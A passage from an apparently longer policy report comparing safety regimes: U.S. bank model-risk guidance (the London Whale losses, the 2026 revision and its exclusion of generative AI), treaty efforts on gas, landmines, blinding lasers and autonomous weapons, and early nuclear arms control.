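The 2007–2009 financial crisis probably influenced the 2011 guidance, but it led the agencies to broaden an existing method rather than invent one. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter known as SR 11-7, does not mention the crisis and refers only to "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". But in the guidance itself, the agencies warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, and gave the example of credit models that fail to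 reflect changes in lending standards. Both problems had contributed to the losses on subprime mortgages.

### The London Whale, 2012

The first big test came nine months later at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. A team in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described this portfolio as protection against a downturn. At the end of 2011 the bank wanted the office to reduce the capital its positions required. Selling the derivatives would have been expensive, so the traders bought others meant to offset them. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. Bruno Iksil placed the trades, and other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

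In January 2012 a rise in the office's VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. The office had been working on a new VaR model for months, partly because staff believed the old one overstated the risk. The bank approved the new model at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million within days, although the traders had not halved their positions.

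The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. One formula measured how far a rate had moved. It should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. This halved the measured volatility, although the bank's internal inquiry could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from the error.

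Fortune (2013) criticised that inquiry for putting much of the blame on junior staff, including an overworked employee who pasted the wrong figures into a spreadsheet, and on executives who had already left. The criticism is fair, because the decision to approve the model mattered more than one person's mistake. The bank's reviewers had noticed that the calculations were manual and prone to error, but they approved the model after limited backtesting. They did so on the understanding that the office would automate it, which it never did. The 2011 guidance had singled out spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk".

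The office had other risk limits besides VaR, and it broke its limits more than 330 times between January and April. By April it was more than 1,000 percent over the limit on how much a small change in the price of credit could affect the portfolio. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, but a senior risk officer in the office thought the numbers looked like "garbage".

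The press reported on the trades in early April. A week later Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, called the matter a "tempest in a teapot". The strategy had already lost more than $1 billion by then, and it lost at least $6.2 billion over 2012. The new VaR model removed a limit that might have stopped the traders from adding to their positions, though it did not directly cause the loss. The bank went back to the old model in May and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records a concern that the model change had made the bank's risk disclosures inadequate.

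The OCC had received much of the relevant information. In its routine reports, the bank told the OCC about the breaches in January and about a new model that would sharply reduce the office's VaR, but the OCC did not ask for an explanation. In early 2012 the bank left the office's figures out of some regular reports, and the OCC did not ask for them until after the press stories. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned to examine the office in 2009 and 2010 but never did.

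In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan to correct failings, including in how it developed and used models, and that September four regulators fined the bank a total of $920 million. In a 300-page report on the affair, a Senate subcommittee recommended, among other things, that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk.

Judging by this episode, the 2011 guidance itself was fairly sound. It already covered spreadsheets, backtesting, independent review and the bias of a model's users. The rest of the safety regime failed. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to see the model's weakness but did not delay it, and the supervisors did not use what the bank had sent them. The guidance was new and banks were still building their review teams, but the OCC had been asking for independent review for almost twelve years.

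Silicon Valley Bank later lowered its measured risk by changing a model, as JPMorgan had. In April 2022 it was over its limit for interest-rate risk, and it brought the measured risk back within the limit by changing its assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. The bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it with a twelve-page document, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

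| | 2000 | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | OCC | OCC and Federal Reserve, joined by the FDIC in 2017 | All three |
| Banks | National banks | All banks they supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion of assets |
| Models | Computer-based financial models | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex methods only, without generative or agentic AI |
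| Review in use | Independent review of every change | At least once a year | As often as the model's risk and purpose warrant |

The 2026 guidance keeps the three parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. Most of the differences concern how firmly the agencies expect banks to follow the guidance. The 2011 text lists many things that banks "should" do, whereas the new one mostly describes what "sound practice" involves. A bank with "an urgent business need" may use a model before validating it, provided that the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use.

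The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this to non-compliance "alone". A footnote in the Federal Reserve text explains that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", the general legal standard for American banks.

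Formally, this change is smaller than it seems. Under rules from 2021, examiners already could not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. In 2000 the OCC had likewise treated reliance on unvalidated models as potentially unsafe and unsound. But some banks, or their examiners, evidently treated the 2011 guidance as stricter than it was. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agency had to clarify in 2025 that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

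The best argument for the new guidance is that it lets banks spend more time on the models that could do the most damage. Suppose a bank has 500 models and four reviewers, who each work 250 days a year. If they treat every model alike, each model gets two days. If only 50 of the models could cause a serious loss, the reviewers could spend 16 days on each of those and still have 200 days for the other 450. Under the new guidance, a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A small bank with a few simple models has even less reason to copy JPMorgan's procedures.

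The cost of the earlier guidance is harder to judge. The OCC acknowledged in 2000 that validation could be expensive, particularly for smaller banks. In 2026 the agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but they did not estimate what the 2011 guidance had cost or how much banks would save. Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, so their feedback is weak evidence unless someone else checks it.

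The $30 billion threshold would not have affected JPMorgan or Silicon Valley Bank, which were both far above it. Critics have a stronger case against the weaker expectations for large banks. At JPMorgan, the pressure to approve a model quickly came from an office that was over its limit, and a manager in that position can easily describe his problem as an urgent business need. The new text also drops the earlier warning about spreadsheets and mentions them only to exclude simple arithmetic from the definition of a model. A VaR model built in a spreadsheet would still count, because it applies statistical theory. But the agencies did not restore the OCC's 2000 warning about model changes that help a bank evade its limits, or adopt the Senate subcommittee's recommendation about models that lower measured risk.

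Relying on the "unsafe or unsound" standard may also make supervisors slower to act. An examiner could once object that a missing review fell short of what the agencies expected. Now the examiner has to show that poor control of models has become a dangerous practice, which is easiest after the bank has lost money. The firmer expectations of 2011 did not prompt anyone to stop the Whale trades, as supporters of the change can point out, but that is mainly an argument for using supervisory powers better.

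### What the guidance leaves out about AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning models, so it applies to one that scores loan applicants but not to a language model that replaces it, even though the applicants and the possible losses are the same. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' principle that a model's risk depends largely on what the bank uses it for. The bank must still choose suitable controls for the language model under its general risk management, but it has no specific guidance on what they should be.

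The exclusion has a reasonable defence. Outcomes analysis needs a prediction that can turn out to be right or wrong, and a chatbot that drafts letters to customers does not make one. The 2011 guidance covered only methods with quantitative output, so it would not have covered many uses of generative AI either. Rules written for loan models might also have led banks to run the wrong tests. The defence is much weaker for a language model that produces a credit score, because the bank can compare the score with what borrowers later do.

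In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects evidence and opinions but imposes no duties. American bank supervisors left this kind of AI out of their own method in 2026, which matters for any proposal to supervise frontier AI the way banks are supervised.

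British and Canadian supervisors chose a wider scope. The principles from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. They require each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and they define models to include those with qualitative output. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a guideline in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI and machine learning, applies to insurers as well as banks, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Both regulators expect more of a bank where its models pose more risk, so supervision can be proportionate and still cover AI.

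## Gas, landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop using a model and fine it if it refuses, but nobody has that power over armies. Rules on weapons are mostly treaties, which bind only the governments that accept them, and a government at war may break them if it thinks that will help it win. Even so, diplomats have tried several times to ban a weapon before anyone used it, whereas engineers and bank supervisors seldom wrote rules about a risk before it had caused a failure.

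### Gas

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague to discuss the laws of war. In one declaration, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". They made this rule in anticipation, since no army had such shells in service.

The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that nobody had properly tested a gas shell, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether it worked or how cruel it was. He also thought it illogical to object to gas when a torpedo could drown hundreds of sailors at once. Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, and by 1914 all the main European powers had accepted it.

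On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Estimates of the death toll range from under 1,500 to 5,000. German officials could argue that they had not broken the Hague declaration on gas, because it covered only projectiles. A better definition would probably not have saved the ban, because a separate Hague rule already prohibited poison of any kind, and Britain, which had protested about Ypres, still released chlorine from its own cylinders five months later. The declaration provided for no inspections or penalties, and it lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the war, as the United States did in 1917.

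Armies used about 124,000 tonnes of chemicals in the First World War. The usual estimate is 1.3 million gas casualties, including about 90,000 deaths. More than half of those deaths were Russian, and Russian records were poor, so the true total could be quite different. If the estimate is roughly right, about 7 percent of gas casualties died, a much smaller share than among men hit by bullets or shells. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1925 that this made gas the more humane weapon. He persuaded few people, perhaps because every country that had fought now had veterans with damaged lungs or eyes.

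In June 1925, ten years after Ypres, governments adopted the Geneva Protocol. It closed the loophole for gas released from cylinders by banning the use in war of all poisonous gases and similar materials, as well as germ weapons. But it did not ban making or storing gas, and it gave nobody the job of checking compliance. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, or against any country outside the protocol. The United States signed the protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

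Italy, a party to the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. Neither victim could retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, the main European armies all had gas but did not use it on each other's troops. This suggests that fear of retaliation did at least as much as the protocol to prevent gas warfare.

Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but during its war with Iran it used mustard gas from 1983 and then tabun, a nerve agent. In March 1984, experts sent to Iran by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that both had been used. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until 1986, partly because several of its members did not want Iran to win. In March 1988, four years after the experts' findings, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between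 3,200 and 5,000 people.

Diplomats were working on a wider ban before Iraq's attacks, and they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997, thirteen years after the UN experts reported. The attacks made the talks more urgent, but the end of the Cold War probably mattered more, since the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's chemical weapons and had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them.

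The convention prohibits making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It also provides for verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it:

1. A new party has 30 days to declare its weapons and the factories that made them.
2. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the list with what they find, seal the stocks and watch the party destroy them.
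3. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients have civilian uses.
4. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory at short notice. No government used this right in the convention's first twenty-five years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the mistake of 1899 by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. Chlorine is legal when a waterworks uses it but counts as a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented.

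Parties to the treaty declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. By then 193 countries had joined the treaty.

Syria had not joined the convention when rockets filled with sarin, another nerve agent, hit suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. They killed hundreds of people; the US government counted 1,429 dead. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove the weapons, and Syria joined within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

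But the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW's members then voted in 2018 to let the organisation name culprits itself. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, about four times as many as his government had declared. A threat of force had led to the removal of a large stockpile in ten months, which no treaty had achieved. Yet inspectors start from a government's own list, and when they prove a violation, punishment depends on countries that may be the violator's allies.

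### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire, and it can stay live for decades after a war. In 1980 governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework to which they add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The protocol on mines prohibited armies from aiming mines at civilians and required them to record the location of pre-planned minefields. It did not apply to civil wars, where armies and rebels were laying many mines, and it did not ban any type of anti-personnel mine outright.

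Surgeons provided much of the evidence of the harm landmines caused. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs war hospitals and looks after the Geneva Conventions, estimated in the mid-1990s that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. In Cambodia, investigators for two human rights groups found that about one person in 236 had lost a limb. Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

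The campaigners also disputed the military case for mines. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided battles. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

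CCW decisions need consensus, so any one government can block them. In May 1996 the parties strengthened the mine protocol but did not ban mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, outside the CCW. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, but the negotiators refused, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear them. Russia, China, India and the United States never joined.

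The Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and roughly 3,400 in 2013. Many countries had poor records in 1999, so the real fall was probably larger. Recorded casualties rose to about 6,300 in 2024, with the most in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty. The treaty appears to have changed its members' behavior and, to some extent, what other armies were willing to do openly.

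The landmine treaty has lasted less well among countries that fear an invasion. Russia has laid mines across much of occupied Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The three Baltic states left that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so it will have to build a new stock. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

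More than 160 countries are still members of the treaty banning landmines. The five that left did so because they had come to think they might need mines, which they had not expected when they accepted the ban. Their view of how mines injure people had not changed.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser of modest power can also burn the retina, the light-detecting layer at the back of the eye, from a kilometre or more away. Sweden had proposed a ban in the 1980s, and the ICRC held meetings of eye doctors, psychologists and military experts between 1989 and 1991. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser for damaging eyesight, and the US Army was about to buy one that mounted on a rifle. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes that May. The Pentagon changed its policy in September and cancelled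 the rifle laser in October.

On 13 October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The last seven words closed the kind of gap that the phrase "sole object" had left in 1899. The protocol defines blindness as an incurable loss of sight to worse than 20/200 on an optician's chart. (Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what someone with normal sight can read from 200.) The protocol also bans sales and gifts of these lasers, but not their manufacture, and it provides for no inspections.

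No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites this as proof that early action works. The ban may have succeeded partly because armies gave up so little. A blinding laser injures people one at a time, as a rifle does, and goggles can stop some wavelengths. Armies kept the lasers they valued, because the protocol does not cover accidental blindness from a rangefinder or attacks on an enemy's optical equipment. They also kept "dazzlers", which overwhelm the eye temporarily. But suppliers to two armies had working weapons in 1995, so at least some use was likely without the ban.

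The negotiators were helped because blinding lasers had low military value, the definition was precise, and the harm was vivid. People who had never seen a battlefield could imagine going blind, and governments could foresee paying for the care of blinded veterans.

Low military value may be the most important of these. The 1899 conference also placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which was just as easy to define. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships were starting to look useful, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign.

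### Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires is not autonomous in this sense.

The idea of an autonomous weapon is older than modern AI. In an interview reported in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, counts anti-personnel mines and warships' missile defences as autonomous weapons. Sailors oversee those defences but do not approve each shot, because the incoming missile is too fast. Gisel thinks the risk is fairly low, since the system fires at sea and at objects that are easy to recognise. He worries more about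 weapons that search for targets, such as munitions that find an enemy radar and dive onto it. The radar might be on a building that civilians also use.

It is not clear how far armies have gone beyond this. Experts have seen no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Activists quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) believe that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. The experts and activists may be describing the same drones. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 18 seconds. A pilot has usually picked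 the target, so the drone is not fully autonomous in the strict sense, but the pilot may be unable to call it off if the target surrenders in that time.

The conditions that made the laser ban possible carry over badly:

| | Gas shells, 1899 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Unknown | Low | High |
| Main harm | Suffocation, not yet seen in war | Permanent blindness | Attacks on the wrong people, which other weapons also cause |
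| Definition | Precise but easy to evade | Precise | Agreed in outline, but broad |
| Result | Gas warfare from 1915 | No known large-scale use | No ban |

Autonomy is valuable because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal, and one person can send out many of them. The harm is also harder to picture than blindness, because a victim's injuries look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. On definition, Gisel points out that designers can build autonomy into any weapon, including a bomb or a missile. OPCW inspectors can measure tanks of chemicals, but autonomy is often a matter of software, so an inspector could count every drone in a warehouse without learning which of them can attack on their own.

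#### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports banning some autonomous weapons, but not all. It supports a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also proposes a ban on weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is almost identical to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the ICRC has a precise definition for part of the problem.

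One reason for the second ban is that people's legal status can change in an instant. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes a protected person, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would reliably detect this change. The ICRC also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of such weapons.

For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. That would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which is a lawful target while they are on board but may be full of civilians an hour later. Under these proposals, a warship could keep its missile defences, but nobody could send an autonomous drone to hunt for people or buses. Radars are military by nature, so the rule would allow a munition that hunts them, even though Gisel worries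 about such a weapon. That may be why the ICRC also wants limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate.

#### The case for a treaty, and the case against

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014. By May 2025, more than 120 countries supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Their main argument is that limits should come before armies depend on these weapons, which campaigners also argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The landmine withdrawals support this argument, since governments do not easily give up a weapon they think they need. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that countries also need a common rule to avoid conflicting national interpretations of the law, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh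 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The United States prefers guidelines that are not legally binding, and in October 2026 it proposed spending five years on them. According to *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian article based on Newsweek's reporting, the United States argues that the laws of war already apply to these weapons, that governments can adopt and update guidelines faster than treaties, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate or excessively cruel by nature, and that autonomy used well may protect civilians better than older weapons do.

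The point about separate rules is sound, since the landmine treaty had that effect. The argument about speed is weaker, because a voluntary guideline may change little. American bridge owners, for example, left an optional calculation of ship-collision risk undone for decades. Mahan made a similar argument about lack of proof in 1899. It is reasonable before anyone has used a weapon, but the weapon's use in war then provides the proof. On protecting civilians, the ICRC replies that wars fought with the most advanced technology have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better results. That is a fair reason to doubt that autonomous weapons would protect civilians better, but it does not test autonomy itself. Such a test would compare similar attacks with and without autonomy, and armies seldom publish enough about individual strikes to make that possible.

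Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages. It accepted that humans must control them but wanted each government to decide how. That would let every army judge its own compliance. Russia also insisted that the talks stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

China has taken neither side. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, says China supports a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". India warned in September against stigmatising new technology.

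#### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. After the 2021 conference, the ICRC complained of missed opportunities. In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts three years to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days in all and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

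The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous and calls for human judgement and control, and for measures to reduce risk at every stage from design to use. The American delegation welcomed the description, which it said had long eluded the group. Austria was less pleased because a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute. According to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets picked by AI before a strike.

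On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a resolution on the subject that the Assembly passed in December 2024. The two texts differed, but the countries most likely to build these weapons were becoming more openly opposed.

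The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, with 128 countries entitled to take part. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. No other government backed the objection. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Early on 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports.

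This was a compromise. The United States had proposed five years of work on guidelines but got two years, with a treaty still possible. Supporters of a treaty got a text to work on but no promise that it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained in the Los Angeles Times that governments were content to keep talking "for the 14th year".

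The members will again need consensus in 2028, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol then as well. CCW members have not banned a weapon since the blinding laser, though they agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing up unexploded munitions. According to РБК-Украина, which relays The Guardian, the consensus rule is why the CCW has produced no new weapons law in thirty years, a slight overstatement given the 2003 protocol.

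Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did over landmines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch notes that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty might stigmatize autonomous weapons even in countries that didn't join, as the landmine ban did to some extent for mines. But armies already had doubts about mines in 1997, whereas they are now investing heavily in autonomy, and the main producers would probably not sign. South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations to begin, still argued in September for keeping them in the CCW, where countries with very different military interests at least talk to each other.

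## Nuclear weapons: crises, fallout, accidents and the controls that followed

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. This disaster was not enough to make governments agree on controls. They tried at the United Nations in 1946, but the talks failed within months.

The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, with advice from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The plan proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on the plants and materials needed to make a bomb. As the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains, the idea relied less on inspectors than on scientists who would run the plants. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946 and added penalties.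 Punishment would be "immediate and certain", and no country could veto it in the Security Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States promised to give up its own bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. Every country would ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to check on the others afterward. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union open its territory to inspection while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the Americans give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

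The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council, where he had a veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto stopped the plan from going further. In August 1945, the month of the bombings, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The bombings had shown governments both how dangerous the bomb was and why they might want one.

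In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a paper on regulating AI, Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons, was not founded until 1957, 12 years after the bombing.

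Four later events did come before new controls:

| Event | Control | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo test, March 1954 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months |
| India's first test, May 1974 | Suppliers' export guidelines, early 1978 | Under 4 years |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Stronger inspections, May 1997 | 6 years |

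### Fallout and the partial test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact reason for the difference is still secret. Physicists usually attribute the higher yield to lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb. The designers had treated it as inert, but it produced extra fuel in the explosion.

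The bomb went off on a coral reef, and the fireball sucked up the ground and scattered it as radioactive dust. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The dust also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen in the Lucky Dragon, 14 miles outside the navy's danger area. The navy had drawn that area to keep spies away, not to protect health. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

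The test was secret until the fishermen came home. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing within about a month. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea because they thought the Soviet Union would use a pause to catch up. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere.

Bravo put fallout on the political agenda, but much of the nine-year delay came from a dispute over verification. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified American documents. A bomb in the atmosphere releases debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, whereas a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 experts from both sides thought 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground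 tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested detection was harder than they had thought. The data were wrong, but they helped stall the talks.

The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the site of some unexplained tremors. They asked for 20 visits a year, enough for about a fifth of the tremors in Soviet territory that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three. If inspectors chose at random, a country that held five secret tests in a year would have had at least one inspected with a probability of

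1 − 0.80⁵ = 67 percent

with 20 visits, and only 14 percent (1 − 0.97⁵) with three. Inspectors would really have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so both figures are probably too low. By 1963 President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six visits, or even five. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that a treaty with some risk of cheating was safer than no treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought inspectors were spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

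A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors. The United States proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev refused until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban crisis had frightened both him and Kennedy. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to having a bomb, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with the Chinese. Their governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. Without the protests over fallout there might have been no talks, but they had gone on for years before Khrushchev changed his mind.

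The treaty dealt with the harm that Bravo had revealed. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American estimate from 2001 that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China continued for years. The superpowers moved their tests underground, but the explosions still sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). The Joint Chiefs had accepted the treaty on condition that the White House met their demands on further testing.

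### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. A long message from Khrushchev on 26 October took almost twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Two days later Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He made the announcement on Radio Moscow, partly because a broadcast was faster than a telegram.

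On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teletype, not the red telephone shown in films, and its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013).

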